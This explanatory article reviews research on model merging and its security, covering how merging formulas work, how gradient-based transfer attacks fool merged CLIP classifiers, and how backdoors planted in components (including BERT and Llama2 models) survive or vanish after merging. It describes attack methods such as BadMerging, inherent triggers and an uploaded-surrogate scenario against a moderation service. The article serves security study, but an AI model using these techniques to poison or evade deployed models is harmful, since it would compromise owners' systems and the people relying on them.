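# Model merging and adversarial transferability: does merging weights give free robustness?

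## What are model merging and transfer attacks?

Model merging combines several trained neural networks into one by arithmetic on their weights, the millions of numbers that determine how a network responds to an input. In a transfer attack, an attacker tries to fool a network they cannot inspect by crafting a misleading input on a similar network and then submitting it to the target. Some researchers suggested that merging makes a model harder to attack without extra effort, but Gangwal and Sharma (2025) argue in *Merge Now, Regret Later* that it gives no such protection against transfer attacks.

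### Fine-tuning and merging

Merging begins with a pretrained model, a large network trained once on broad data. Other people then fine-tune it, which means they continue the training on a smaller dataset for one job, such as recognising traffic signs. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) describes fine-tuning as ordinary training that starts from the pretrained weights. In most of the image experiments on merging, the pretrained model is CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. CLIP takes the names of new categories as text input, so fine-tuning it on a new task adds no parameters and every fine-tuned copy keeps the same shape. Merging needs the shapes to match because it combines weights position by position.

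Fine-tuning greatly improves a model's accuracy on one task. Over seven image tasks, Gangwal and Sharma measured an average accuracy of 46.07% for the pretrained CLIP model and 92.69% for seven fine-tuned models, each on its own task. But an organisation that wants all seven skills must then store and run seven models. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) gives this as one drawback of keeping a model per task; another is that models trained separately cannot use what related tasks have in common. The traditional alternative is multitask learning, where a developer trains one network on all the datasets together. This is expensive, and the developer must have all the data at once. Often nobody has it all, because people publish fine-tuned models without disclosing much about the data behind them, as *AdaMerging* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out.

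Merging avoids the problem because it needs only the weights, which anyone can download. Gangwal and Sharma cite a count of more than 30,000 merged models on Hugging Face, the main public repository for model weights.

Merging differs from ensembling, an older practice in which several models process the same input and the user averages their outputs. An ensemble of ten models needs about ten times the memory and computation of one model, while a merged model needs the same amount as any single model that went into it.

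Naively merging the weights of two networks that were trained entirely separately can destroy the accuracy of both, as Yadav and colleagues note from earlier work. Starting both networks from the same pretrained model usually prevents this. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP twice, independently, and plotted the error over the plane through the pretrained model and the two fine-tuned models. The low-error region was shaped like a basin, and its best point lay between the three models. For this reason, the models that go into a merge, called its components, nearly always come from one pretrained model.

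### The merging formulas

Write θ₀ for the weights of the pretrained model and θ₁, θ₂, …, θ_T for the weights of T components. Weight averaging takes the plain mean:

θ_merged = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_T) / T

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, proposed working with the changes that fine-tuning makes instead of the finished weights. A component's task vector is its weights minus the pretrained weights:

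τ_t = θ_t − θ₀

Task arithmetic adds up the task vectors, multiplies the sum by a scaling coefficient λ, and adds the result to the pretrained weights:

θ_merged = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_T)

With a single task vector and λ = 1, the formula gives back the component. With several task vectors, Ilharco and colleagues chose the λ that worked best on held-out data. When they merged pairs of CLIP components this way, the merged model kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the two separate models.

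Weight averaging is a special case of task arithmetic. Set λ = 1/T and substitute the definition of the task vector:

θ₀ + (1/T)(θ₁ + … + θ_T − Tθ₀) = θ₀ + (θ₁ + … + θ_T)/T − θ₀ = (θ₁ + … + θ_T)/T

For example, suppose a weight is 1.0 in the pretrained model and 1.4 and 0.8 in the two components. The mean is 1.1. Task arithmetic adds the changes, +0.4 and −0.2, to get +0.2. With λ = 1/2, it then adds half of that sum to the pretrained value, which also gives 1.0 + 0.1 = 1.1.

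For seven components, then, weight averaging is task arithmetic with λ = 1/7, or about 0.143. Tuning λ usually gives a higher value. Yang and colleagues found the best accuracy at λ = 0.3 in an eight-task test, where averaging corresponds to λ = 0.125. Both merges move away from the pretrained model in the same direction, but the tuned one goes 2.4 times as far. Going further can raise or lower accuracy. On eight image tasks, Yadav and colleagues report 65.8% average accuracy for weight averaging and 70.1% for task arithmetic with a tuned coefficient. With λ fixed at a recommended default of 0.4, task arithmetic reached only 60.4%.

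### What the more elaborate methods repair

TIES-Merging reduces interference between task vectors. Many changes in a task vector barely matter for its own task but interfere with changes that are important for another. Sometimes two components also change the same weight in opposite directions, and the changes partly cancel. The method keeps only the largest changes in each task vector (the top 20% in the standard recipe), picks the direction with the greater total change for each weight, and averages only the changes in that direction. In the example above, if both changes survived the trimming, TIES-Merging would discard the −0.2 and keep the full +0.4, before scaling.

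AdaMerging learns a separate coefficient λ for each task vector, or for each layer of each task vector, instead of using one λ for all of them. It adjusts these coefficients to make the merged model's predictions on unlabelled test inputs more confident. Yang and colleagues found that the inputs with the most confident predictions also tended to have the smallest errors, so the method uses confidence as a substitute for correctness.

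Representation surgery corrects a model after merging. *Representation Surgery for Multi-Task Model Merging* (2024) found that the features a merged model computes for an image (the internal numbers from which it picks a label) differ from those the matching component computes, a mismatch called "representation bias". A small add-on module for each task estimates this mismatch and subtracts it. According to a follow-up, *SurgeryV2* (2024), the mismatch is largest for weight averaging, smaller for task arithmetic and smaller still for AdaMerging.

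AdaMerging and representation surgery both need a short round of optimisation on unlabelled inputs, so they are not strictly training-free, although neither uses the original training data or any labels. Surgery also needs the component models for comparison.

In this literature a "stronger" merging method is simply one whose merged models have higher average accuracy across the tasks. The word carries no claim about resistance to attack. Gangwal and Sharma measured these averages on their seven tasks with ViT-B/32, one of the smaller image networks in the CLIP family:

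| Model | Average accuracy (%) | With representation surgery (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 46.07 | – |
| Weight averaging | 66.18 | 81.77 |
| Task arithmetic | 73.11 | 82.86 |
| TIES-Merging | 74.28 | 84.16 |
| AdaMerging | 79.05 | 85.74 |
| Seven components, each on its own task | 92.69 | – |

The ranking is the same in both columns, though Gangwal and Sharma treat task arithmetic and TIES-Merging as roughly equal. Surgery makes more difference than the choice of method, since weight averaging with surgery beats AdaMerging without it. Even the best merge scores about seven points below the separate components, so merging lowers accuracy before any attack. On some tasks, merged models do worse than the pretrained model, which the averages don't show. Task arithmetic scored 58.13% on naming car models, compared with 59.73% for the pretrained model.

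### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a model's prediction changes. For an image x and a model f, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with no pixel value changed by more than ε

The limit ε is the perturbation budget. Gangwal and Sharma mostly used ε = 16/255. Digital images usually store brightness in steps from 0 to 255, so this lets the attacker shift any pixel by up to 16 steps, about 6% of the full range. The attacks worked less well at that budget on MNIST, a set of greyscale handwritten digits, and Gangwal and Sharma raised it to 0.3, or 30% of the range, for that dataset.

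The definition compares the prediction on the altered image with the prediction on the original image, whether or not the original prediction was right. Gangwal and Sharma's main measure, the attack success rate, is likewise the share of test inputs whose predicted label changes under attack. If a model mistook a lorry for a bus and the attack changed its answer to "tram", that would count as a success even though the original answer was already wrong. This matters for merged models in particular, since the weight-averaged model in the table gets about a third of its answers wrong without any attack.

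Attacks differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's full weights and can compute exactly how each pixel affects its output. In a transfer attack, the attacker lacks the weights of the model under attack (the target), so they build adversarial examples on another model (the surrogate) and use them on the target. This works because adversarial examples often fool models other than the one they were built on, even models with a different architecture or training data, as long as the models do the same task.

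A query-based attack needs no surrogate. The attacker sends the target many slightly different inputs and uses the outputs to improve the next attempt. Square Attack, the example in Gangwal and Sharma's study, alters square patches of pixels at random places and keeps a change if it moves the target's scores toward a wrong answer. The study limits the attack to 500 queries per image.

An untargeted attack succeeds when the model's prediction changes to any other label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label. Targeted attacks transfer much less easily. Gangwal and Sharma's main results are for untargeted attacks.

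The relative transfer rate compares a transfer attack with a white-box one. It is the mean attack success rate on the merged models divided by the white-box success rate on the surrogate, the model the adversarial examples were built on. At 100%, the examples fooled the merged models, on average, as often as they fooled the surrogate. The rate can exceed 100% because a surrogate is sometimes harder to fool than the targets.

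### How gradient attacks work

Most attacks in this literature adapt the method used to train models. Training computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is, and then the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the input image's pixels, and adjusts the pixels slightly to increase the loss.

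The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

The sign function keeps only the direction for each pixel, up or down, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the whole budget in whichever direction increases the loss. FGSM is quick, but its single large step can overshoot because the gradient describes the loss accurately only very near the original image.

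Iterated attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. The basic version, I-FGSM, clips any pixel that a step would move outside the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same but starts from a random point within the budget. Gangwal and Sharma take ten steps of 1.6/255 each, which use the full budget of 16/255 if they all go in the same direction.

I-FGSM and PGD generally do best in white-box attacks, and researchers have developed variants that aim at transfer:

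- NI-FGSM adds momentum, so that each step carries over part of the direction of earlier steps, and it computes the gradient at a point slightly ahead of the current image.
- TI-FGSM blurs the gradient before each step, which makes the perturbation depend less on exact pixel positions.

All of these methods need a model whose gradients the attacker can compute. If a service keeps its weights private, the attacker must find a surrogate, and merging affects how easy one is to find.

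### The attacker's position

Gangwal and Sharma study a setting with an owner and an attacker. The owner downloads several fine-tuned models from a public repository, merges them and offers the result as an online service. Users can send images and read the answers, but the merged weights stay private. The attacker wants the service to give a wrong answer for a particular image.

Their example is an image moderation service. An attacker fine-tunes a public pretrained model to detect guns and uploads it. The service's owner, who needs a filter for guns, drugs and gore, downloads this model and merges it with others. The attacker then uses their own copy of the gun detector as the surrogate to alter a picture of a gun, and submits the picture to the service. The uploaded model contains no hidden behaviour, and it would work if the owner tested it for gun detection. The attacker's only advantage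 is having an exact copy of one of the merged models.

The attacker in this threat model knows three things:

- that the service runs on a merged model;
- which architecture the model has;
- the weights of either the pretrained model or one component.

The attacker doesn't have the merged weights or any task's training data, but does have some suitable unlabelled images. In the experiments, the attacker always holds the component model for the task under attack, such as the traffic-sign model when targeting traffic signs. An attacker with a component for an unrelated task would presumably be in a weaker position.

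An attacker can easily get the pretrained model, since anyone can download CLIP. Getting the right component is harder, but plausible where owners build from public parts, and an attacker can improve the odds by uploading a useful one. Gangwal and Sharma themselves question the assumption that the attacker knows the architecture, and they ran a further experiment using a surrogate with a different architecture, a ResNet-50.

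### Three meanings of robustness

Papers on merging use "robustness" for at least three properties, and a good part of the dispute comes from sliding between them.

Robustness to natural shifts in data means that a model keeps its accuracy when inputs differ from its training data for ordinary reasons, such as being sketches instead of photographs. Wortsman and colleagues mean this kind of robustness when they write that averaging improves robustness. They averaged 72 versions of CLIP, all fine-tuned on ImageNet photographs. The averaged model was marginally less accurate than the best single version on ImageNet (79.97% against 80.38%) but clearly more accurate over five shifted test sets (51.45% against 47.83%). Yang and colleagues likewise report that AdaMerging beat task arithmetic by an average of 8.45% under seven kinds of shift, but neither study's test used inputs chosen by an adversary.

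A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training, often by poisoning the data. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) describes the compromised model as behaving normally on clean inputs and giving the attacker's chosen output only when a particular trigger appears, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. In model merging, the attacker corrupts one component before the owner merges it, and merging works as a defence if the trigger no longer produces that output in the merged model. The phrase "free lunch" entered the discussion as a claim about backdoors.

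Robustness to adversarial examples is a finished model's resistance to attacks that alter only its input. The attacker has planted nothing in the model and exploits weaknesses that the model acquired during normal training. The defence works if small, deliberately chosen perturbations do not change the prediction.

Evidence for one of these properties is poor evidence for another. A model can handle sketches well and still change its answer after an imperceptible perturbation, because the sketches weren't chosen to exploit its weaknesses. Likewise, removing a planted trigger doesn't show how the model responds to perturbations that need no trigger. Merging could therefore weaken a backdoor in one component and leave the merged model just as exposed to transfer attacks. Gangwal and Sharma's objection to the free lunch is consistent with this, since they accept that merging may mitigate backdoors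 and dispute only that the benefit extends to adversarial examples.

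## Where did the claim of free robustness come from?

The claim grew out of research on other kinds of robustness. In 2022, Wortsman and colleagues showed that averaged models perform better on unfamiliar kinds of images. Two years later, another group found that averaging weakens backdoors, and called this a free lunch. In August 2025, a small study suggested, on much weaker evidence, that averaging might also make models more robust to adversarial examples.

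### Model soups

Developers usually fine-tune a model many times with different settings, keep the version that scores best on held-out data, and discard the rest. Wortsman and colleagues, who were not working on security, instead averaged the versions' weights and called the result a model soup. The versions in a soup all learn the same task and differ only in settings such as the learning rate, whereas the merges in Gangwal and Sharma's work combine models for different tasks.

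The plain average of the 72 CLIP versions gained 3.6 percentage points on the shifted test sets but lost a little accuracy on ImageNet. Wortsman and colleagues preferred a more selective recipe, the greedy soup, which avoids that loss. It starts with the best version, tries adding the others one at a time, and keeps each one only if accuracy on held-out images does not fall. The greedy soup kept five of the 72 versions and scored 81.03% on ImageNet and 50.75% on the shifted sets. An ensemble of the versions scored slightly higher, at 81.19% and 50.77%, but the soup takes only as much compute to run as one model.

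The gain was smaller when the starting model was stronger. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned 58 versions of ViT-G, a much larger image network, and the greedy soup kept 14 of them. Its mean accuracy on the shifted sets was 85.02%, compared with 84.68% for the single version that did best on those sets.

Wortsman and colleagues already presented robustness as a gain from soups that requires no training beyond the search developers run anyway. They write in their abstract that averaging "often improves accuracy and robustness", but this robustness is only to natural shifts. Soups also lack at least one benefit of ensembles, which is better calibration (a closer match between a model's confidence and its accuracy), so it would be risky to assume that a soup inherits whatever protection an ensemble offers.

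### Merging as a treatment for backdoors

*Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced merging to security as a defence against backdoors. It considers someone who has downloaded a language model from a public repository and suspects that it contains a backdoor. Most defences need something this person doesn't have, such as the training data or examples known to be clean. Other models for the same task are easier to find. Arora and colleagues proposed downloading a few of them and averaging their weights with those of the suspect model. The extra models can have backdoors too, as long as the triggers differ.

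Most of the experiments used BERT, a fairly small language model, on four classification tasks: judging whether film reviews are positive (SST-2), spotting offensive posts (OLID), sorting news by topic (AG News), and deciding whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI). For each task, Arora and colleagues trained one clean model and five models with different backdoors, corrupting 20% of the training examples for each backdoor. The triggers ranged from crude to subtle:

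- BadNet inserts rare strings, such as "cf", into the text.
- InsertSent adds a fixed sentence, such as "I watched this movie".
- Syntactic rephrases the text to give it an unusual grammatical structure.
- LWS replaces words with synonyms.
- BITE works in many words that the corrupted training data associates with the attacker's label.

The attack success rate in this study is the percentage of triggered inputs that get the label the attacker chose. This is stricter than the measure in Gangwal and Sharma's study, where any change of label counts. On film reviews, the rates were as follows:

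| Trigger | Backdoored model alone (%) | Merged with one clean model (%) | All six models merged (%) | Clean model alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 100.0 | 59.3 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| InsertSent | 100.0 | 34.7 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Syntactic | 95.7 | 38.5 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
| LWS | 97.9 | 66.1 | 32.0 | 21.5 |
| BITE | 81.5 | 58.0 | 47.5 | 41.4 |

Merging a backdoored model with a single clean one helped, but every backdoor still worked on at least a third of the inputs. Merging all six models brought most of the attack success rates close to those of the clean model. Merging only the five backdoored models worked almost as well, with rates of 4.0% for InsertSent and 17.3% for BadNet. None of these merges reduced accuracy on ordinary reviews. The six-model merge scored 92.9%, against an average of 92.4% for the backdoored models.

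The success rate fell from about 95% to 26% on average over all four tasks, but it fell to 2.8% on news topics and only to 50.5% on offensive posts. Another defence, DAN, did better than merging on two of the tasks, although it requires knowing in advance exactly how many inputs carry a trigger.

The last column of the table shows that the clean model, which has no backdoor, still gives the attacker's label on 41.4% of the BITE inputs. This is probably because these triggers rewrite the text, and the rewriting alone can mislead a normal model. Arora and colleagues treat the clean model's rate as an approximate lower limit and note that merging more models does not push the attack's success rate below it. Merging therefore removed most of the backdoor's effect but left the model's ordinary mistakes in place. Adversarial examples exploit ordinary mistakes, so there is some reason to doubt that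 the result would carry over to them.

### How far the backdoor result reaches

Arora and colleagues varied the conditions to see when the defence fails. The number of partners mattered when the partners were trained on different data. When they merged a backdoored film-review model with a clean model trained on another set of film reviews, from IMDB, the BadNet trigger still worked 99.5% of the time. Adding clean models trained on Yelp and Amazon reviews cut the rate to 13.1%. They also merged the backdoored model with pairs drawn from eight sentiment models on Hugging Face, whose training they knew very little about, and success rates again fell substantially.

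The length of training also mattered. Merging a backdoored model trained for nine passes through the data with a clean model trained for three left the attack with a success rate of 67.3%, much higher than for the other combinations of training lengths. This weakness largely disappeared when Arora and colleagues merged six models, using 200 random combinations of training lengths.

The merging method made almost no difference. On film reviews, the average attack success rate was 23.1% for weight averaging, 22.8% for TIES-Merging and 23.5% for Fisher merging, which weights each parameter by an estimate of its importance. The defence also worked on larger language models, where the BadNet trigger succeeded 7.0% of the time after merging on Llama2-7B and 5.0% on Mistral-7B.

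Arora and colleagues also tested models that write text instead of choosing a label. They downloaded backdoored models from a public competition on detecting backdoors. With the usual decoding method, these models produced a malicious string for 98.5% of the triggered prompts. After merging with a clean model, the rate was 2.0%.

On LAMBADA, a test of predicting words in a passage, this merged model scored 55.5%, which was better than the backdoored model's 50.0% but worse than the clean model's 61.8%. An owner who knew which model was clean would do better to use it alone, so merging is useful when the owner can't tell.

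Arora and colleagues reasoned that people already merge models to improve performance, so any defence that comes with merging is a "cost-free bonus". They restricted the claim to backdoors and ran no experiments with adversarial examples. They listed as limitations that the models must share an architecture and do the same kind of task. They also said that the result is empirical and needs a theory.

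### Why averaging weakens a backdoor

Their informal explanation is that merging dilutes the backdoor's influence because only a minority of the merged models have it. Suppose, for example, that four models classify film reviews, and for a certain positive review each model scores "positive" 5 points above "negative". One of the models has a backdoor, and its trigger adds 8 points to "negative". When the trigger is present, that model on its own gives the wrong answer, with "negative" ahead by 3 points.

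The trigger adds nothing in the other three models. If the merge behaves like an average of the four, the trigger adds

(8 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 2

points to "negative". That is less than the margin of 5, so "positive" still wins by 3.

In general, suppose the trigger adds b points in one of n models and the correct class leads by m points. The merged model gives the right answer as long as b/n is smaller than m, so merging more models helps, and a stronger backdoor requires more of them. If the trigger added 24 points instead of 8, the average would be 6 and the four-model merge would fail. This may have happened with the backdoored model that trained for longer than its clean partner. Merging five backdoored models can remove their backdoors for the same reason, since each trigger affects only one model and the other four respond to it as clean models would.

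The example is simplified because it averages the models' scores, as an ensemble does, while merging averages their weights. A network's scores are not a simple function of its weights, but the two methods can still give similar results. Wortsman and colleagues compared soups and ensembles of two models and found that their accuracies rose and fell together, except when the models had been fine-tuned at high learning rates. Dilution is therefore a reasonable but unproven picture of merging.

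Dilution also depends on the other models not responding to the trigger. If an input adds 8 points to "negative" in all four models, the average is also 8, which exceeds the margin of 5, so merging doesn't help. A planted trigger normally works in only one component, but an adversarial example exploits a weakness that nobody planted, and components fine-tuned from the same pretrained model could easily share such weaknesses.

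### Backdoors that survive merging

Later work confirmed that merging removes ordinary backdoors. It also showed that an attacker who expects the merge can get around the defence.

In *BadMerging* (2024), Zhang, Chi and colleagues studied CLIP image classifiers, including merges of models for different tasks, which Arora and colleagues had not covered. Existing backdoor attacks that worked well on single models succeeded less than 20% of the time on the merged models. Zhang and colleagues traced this to the scaling coefficients in the merging formulas. A small coefficient shrinks everything a component model learned, including the backdoor.

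They then designed an attack to work at any coefficient. It succeeded more than 90% of the time even though the attacker supplied only one component, and the defences they tested did not stop it. The attack could also affect tasks that other people had contributed. In one example, the attacker supplies a model for CIFAR-100, a general image-recognition dataset, and the merged model then labels a speed-limit sign as a stop sign when the trigger is present.

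*Backdoor Vectors*, which appeared in October 2025, compares old and new attacks under the same conditions. Each merge averages one backdoored model with nine clean models for the same task. These are the success rates with two datasets:

| Attack | CIFAR-100 (%) | ImageNet100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor (BadNets) | 0.2 | 0.26 |
| Ordinary backdoor, strengthened | 12.23 | 29.45 |
| BadMerging | 27.29 | 84.01 |
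| BadMerging, strengthened | 97.21 | 99.99 |

The strengthened versions combine several backdoors into one. The top row supports Arora and colleagues, since the ordinary backdoor almost disappears. The bottom row shows an attack that remains almost as effective after merging with nine clean models. An owner would not notice it from the model's accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the merged model with the strongest backdoor scored 89.69% on clean images, compared with 89.70% for a merge of only clean models.

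The explanation in *Backdoor Vectors* depends on where the trigger comes from. An ordinary trigger is an arbitrary pattern that has no effect until a component is trained to respond to it. BadMerging uses what *Backdoor Vectors* calls an inherent trigger, a patch covering about 1% of the image that exploits a weakness already present in the pretrained model. The patch works on the pretrained model before any backdoored component exists, and it still works after merging only clean models.

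An inherent trigger is therefore similar to an adversarial example, although it changes a few pixels a lot instead of many pixels slightly. It also resembles the case in the invented example where the input affects all four models, so averaging them doesn't dilute the effect. Inherent triggers are some of the clearest evidence in the backdoor literature that merging clean models can preserve a weakness from their shared starting point.

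*Backdoor Vectors* also proposes a defence. The owner trains a model with a simple backdoor, such as a white square, works out how the backdoor changed the weights, and subtracts that change from the merged model. Because inherent backdoors change the weights in similar ways, the subtraction can weaken one that the owner has never seen. On ImageNet100, the defence cut BadMerging's success rate from 84.01% to 66.83%, but it cut the strengthened version's rate only from 99.99% to 99.83%.

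Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Purity to Peril*, found the opposite of Arora and colleagues' result. They produced components that each appear harmless but combine into a model with a backdoor. Attacks succeeded no more often than random guessing on the separate components, but close to 100% of the time on the merged model. They showed this with image models, BERT and large language models, on 12 datasets in total. Even detectors given extensive information about the attack found nothing wrong with the components, so an owner who checked each one before merging would probably have missed the backdoor.

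None of this contradicts the measurements in *Here's a Free Lunch*. The backdoors in that study came from attacks designed for single models, and merging removed most of their effect. But attackers adapt once they know about a defence, so only a narrower finding holds up, that merging several models usually removes a backdoor whose maker did not plan for merging.

### The poster on adversarial examples

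Gangwal and Sharma (2025) extended the claim to adversarial examples in a poster, *Investigating Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Model Merging*, presented in August 2025 at ASIA CCS, a computer security conference. They tested transfer attacks against merged models, using either the pretrained model or a fine-tuned component as the surrogate, across two merging methods and three datasets.

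Gangwal and Sharma reported three results:

- The attack success rate on the merged model was no higher than on the surrogate in 46 of 48 cases.
- Switching to a stronger merging method lowered the success rate or left it unchanged in 15 of 24 cases.
- The pretrained model was a weaker surrogate than a fine-tuned component.

Gangwal and Sharma tentatively concluded from the first two results that merging "could provide" a free lunch of adversarial robustness, and they listed theoretical analysis and statistical validation as future work. The phrase "free lunch" comes from Arora and colleagues, whose paper is one of the two references on the poster.

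The hedge was justified, because both results are weaker than they look. The attacker builds the examples specifically to fool the surrogate, with full access to its weights, so they should work best on the surrogate whether or not the target is a merged model. Counting cases also leaves out the size of the difference. A success rate of 98% on the merged model and 99% on the surrogate would count in favour of merging, though the owner would have gained almost nothing. Showing that merging provides the protection would require comparing the merged model with an unmerged target under the same attack.

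The result on stronger merging methods could easily be chance. The attack success rate rose in nine of the 24 cases and did not rise in the other 15, which may include some where it stayed the same. A fair coin gives 15 or more heads in 24 tosses about 15% of the time. The cases are probably not independent either, since the same datasets and surrogates recur. At most, the count suggests that stronger merging did not consistently make attacks easier in this small test.

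The third result is a warning to owners, and it was presented as one in the talk that accompanied the poster. If a fine-tuned component is the better surrogate, an owner who merges publicly available components gives attackers a better tool than the pretrained model alone. Gangwal and Sharma write in their slides that the risk of transfer attacks is real, just before the line about a free lunch.

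A month later, *Merge Now, Regret Later* rejected the idea of free robustness on the basis of a much larger set of experiments. In it, Gangwal and Sharma call free adversarial robustness the "prevailing notion" about merging and connect two works with it, the paper by Arora and colleagues and their own poster. Calling the backdoor result "adversarial robustness" is defensible in a broad sense, since a backdoor is a kind of adversarial attack, but it makes the notion sound better supported than it was. For adversarial examples in particular, the only support they cite is their poster, which had claimed only a possibility.

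## What did the largest test of transfer attacks on merged models find?

*Merge Now, Regret Later* covers eight merging methods, seven datasets and six attacks, which makes it a much larger test than the poster. Gangwal and Sharma found that adversarial examples built on the pretrained model or on a component model usually fool the merged model too. They report an average relative transfer rate of 98.5% for the strongest attack.

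That average covers two kinds of attacker. An attacker with the right component changed the merged models' answers about 95% of the time. An attacker with only the pretrained model succeeded about 67% of the time with the same attack, and only 18% of the time with the least effective attack in the study.

### How the experiment worked

Every merged model in the study combines seven CLIP ViT-B/32 components, one for each dataset. Gangwal and Sharma merged them by weight averaging, task arithmetic, TIES-Merging and AdaMerging. They also made a version of each with representation surgery, which gives eight merged models in all. Merging costs much more accuracy on some datasets than on others:

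| Dataset | What the model identifies | Classes | Pretrained model (%) | Component (%) | Weight averaging (%) | AdaMerging with surgery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Car models | 196 | 59.7 | 77.7 | 63.3 | 68.5 |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 10 | 48.3 | 99.7 | 87.3 | 99.5 |
| EuroSAT | Land use in satellite images | 10 | 45.5 | 99.9 | 72.5 | 96.4 |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 43 | 32.6 | 98.7 | 53.0 | 87.2 |
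| SVHN | Digits in photographs of house numbers | 10 | 31.6 | 97.5 | 64.5 | 89.4 |
| RESISC45 | Scenes photographed from above | 45 | 60.7 | 96.0 | 71.8 | 87.5 |
| DTD | Textures | 47 | 44.0 | 79.4 | 50.9 | 71.6 |
| Average | | | 46.1 | 92.7 | 66.2 | 85.7 |

The best merge is almost as accurate as the component model on handwritten digits, but on traffic signs the weight-averaged model misclassifies nearly half the signs even without an attack.

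Five of the six attacks use gradients: FGSM, I-FGSM, PGD, NI-FGSM and TI-FGSM. Gangwal and Sharma ran each of them twice, once with the pretrained model as the surrogate and once with the component for the dataset under attack. Square Attack needs no surrogate, so they ran it directly on the merged models. They built adversarial examples from half of each set of test images and evaluated the merged models on the other half.

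The paper counts 336 attack settings (8 merged models × 7 datasets × 6 attacks). Counting both surrogates for the gradient attacks gives 616 success rates, but these all describe the same eight merged models, so they are far from 616 independent tests. The paper's statistical tests compare merging methods with one another, and none covers the headline transfer rate.

The experiments also use only one perturbation budget per dataset, so they do not show how quickly the attacks' success rates would fall with a smaller budget.

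### Calculating a relative transfer rate

To get a relative transfer rate, divide the mean success rate on the merged models by the success rate on the surrogate. Take traffic signs as an example, with NI-FGSM as the attack and the pretrained model as the surrogate. The adversarial examples changed the pretrained model's own answer 80.03% of the time. Their success rates on the merged models were as follows:

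| Merging method | Without surgery (%) | With surgery (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | 74.76 | 65.46 |
| Task arithmetic | 59.08 | 51.78 |
| TIES-Merging | 63.97 | 58.27 |
| AdaMerging | 63.71 | 58.78 |

These eight numbers add up to 495.81, so their mean is 61.98%. Dividing by the success rate on the surrogate gives

61.98 / 80.03 = 0.774, or 77.4%

With the traffic-sign component as the surrogate, the attack succeeded 99.24% of the time on that component and an average of 96.47% of the time on the merged models, a relative rate of 97.2%.

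Gangwal and Sharma take a relative rate of 80% to mean that 80% of the images that fooled the surrogate also fooled the merged models. The formula doesn't measure this, because it compares two success rates regardless of which images produced them. Suppose an attacker alters 100 images. The surrogate changes its answer on images 1 to 50, and the merged model changes its answer on images 31 to 80. Both success rates are 50%, so the relative rate is 100%, even though only 20 of the 50 images that fooled the surrogate also fooled the merged model.

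The rate also covers only attacks on merged models, so a high rate shows that the attack works on them but not that merging made them easier to attack.

### Results for the strongest attack

NI-FGSM transferred best overall. These are the results for each dataset, with the success rates on the eight merged models averaged:

| Dataset | Pretrained surrogate: success on itself (%) | Success on merged models (%) | Relative rate (%) | Component surrogate: success on itself (%) | Success on merged models (%) | Relative rate (%) |
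|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 87.6 | 87.8 | 100.2 | 97.9 | 97.6 | 99.7 |
| MNIST | 94.2 | 52.7 | 55.9 | 99.9 | 99.5 | 99.6 |
| EuroSAT | 62.1 | 69.8 | 112.5 | 100.0 | 95.6 | 95.6 |
| GTSRB | 80.0 | 62.0 | 77.4 | 99.2 | 96.5 | 97.2 |
| SVHN | 89.9 | 55.5 | 61.7 | 98.9 | 93.9 | 94.9 |
| RESISC45 | 75.6 | 74.5 | 98.5 | 98.7 | 96.5 | 97.8 |
| DTD | 32.7 | 63.4 | 194.1 | 88.8 | 84.0 | 94.6 |

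The component results are strong evidence that merging does not block transfer attacks. On six of the seven datasets, the attacker changed the merged models' answers more than 93% of the time. The rate was 84% on the textures dataset, where the attack was also less successful on the component itself.

With the pretrained surrogate, the relative rates range from 56% to 194%. The highest, for textures, raises the overall average from about 91% to 98.5%. The median of all 14 rates is 97.5%, so a high rate is still typical.

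Gangwal and Sharma write that the rate exceeds 95% in 10 of the 14 cases, but by their published figures it is nine. When the component is the surrogate, the rates for house numbers and textures are just under 95%, at 94.92% and 94.61%. The slip makes little difference to the argument.

A bigger problem is that the relative rate is misleading about which surrogate is better. Examples built on the components changed the merged models' answers 95% of the time, compared with 67% for examples built on the pretrained model. Yet the relative rate averages 97% for the components and 100% for the pretrained model. The pretrained model's relative rate is high because that model was itself hard to fool on some datasets, which made the denominator small.

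It is not clear why the attack did so badly on the pretrained model itself. Gangwal and Sharma suggest that the model's low accuracy plays a part, and that noise in its gradients may hide the direction that would fool it, a problem known as gradient masking. Their results with Square Attack count against masking. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so masking shouldn't stop it, yet it changed the pretrained model's answer on only 28.7% of the texture images. It might have done better with more than 500 queries, but the result gives no evidence that the model is easy to fool without using gradients.

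Low accuracy could matter because the gradient attacks raise the loss on the correct label. If a model's answer is already wrong, raising that loss doesn't have to change it. The pretrained model is wrong about 56% of the texture images, so this may apply to many of them. But low accuracy can't be the full explanation, because the pretrained model is even less accurate on house numbers, and there the attack succeeded on it 89.9% of the time.

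For an owner, the 67% matters more than the relative rate, and it is still high for an attack that needs only the public CLIP model. If an attacker tries two pictures and the attempts are independent, at least one would change the model's answer about 89% of the time.

### How much depends on the attack

The other gradient attacks transferred less well. The table gives averages over the seven datasets:

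| Attack | Pretrained surrogate: relative rate (%) | Success on merged models (%) | Component surrogate: relative rate (%) | Success on merged models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NI-FGSM | 100 | 67 | 97 | 95 |
| PGD | 84 | 57 | 96 | 94 |
| FGSM | 83 | 48 | 95 | 66 |
| I-FGSM | 77 | 51 | 93 | 89 |
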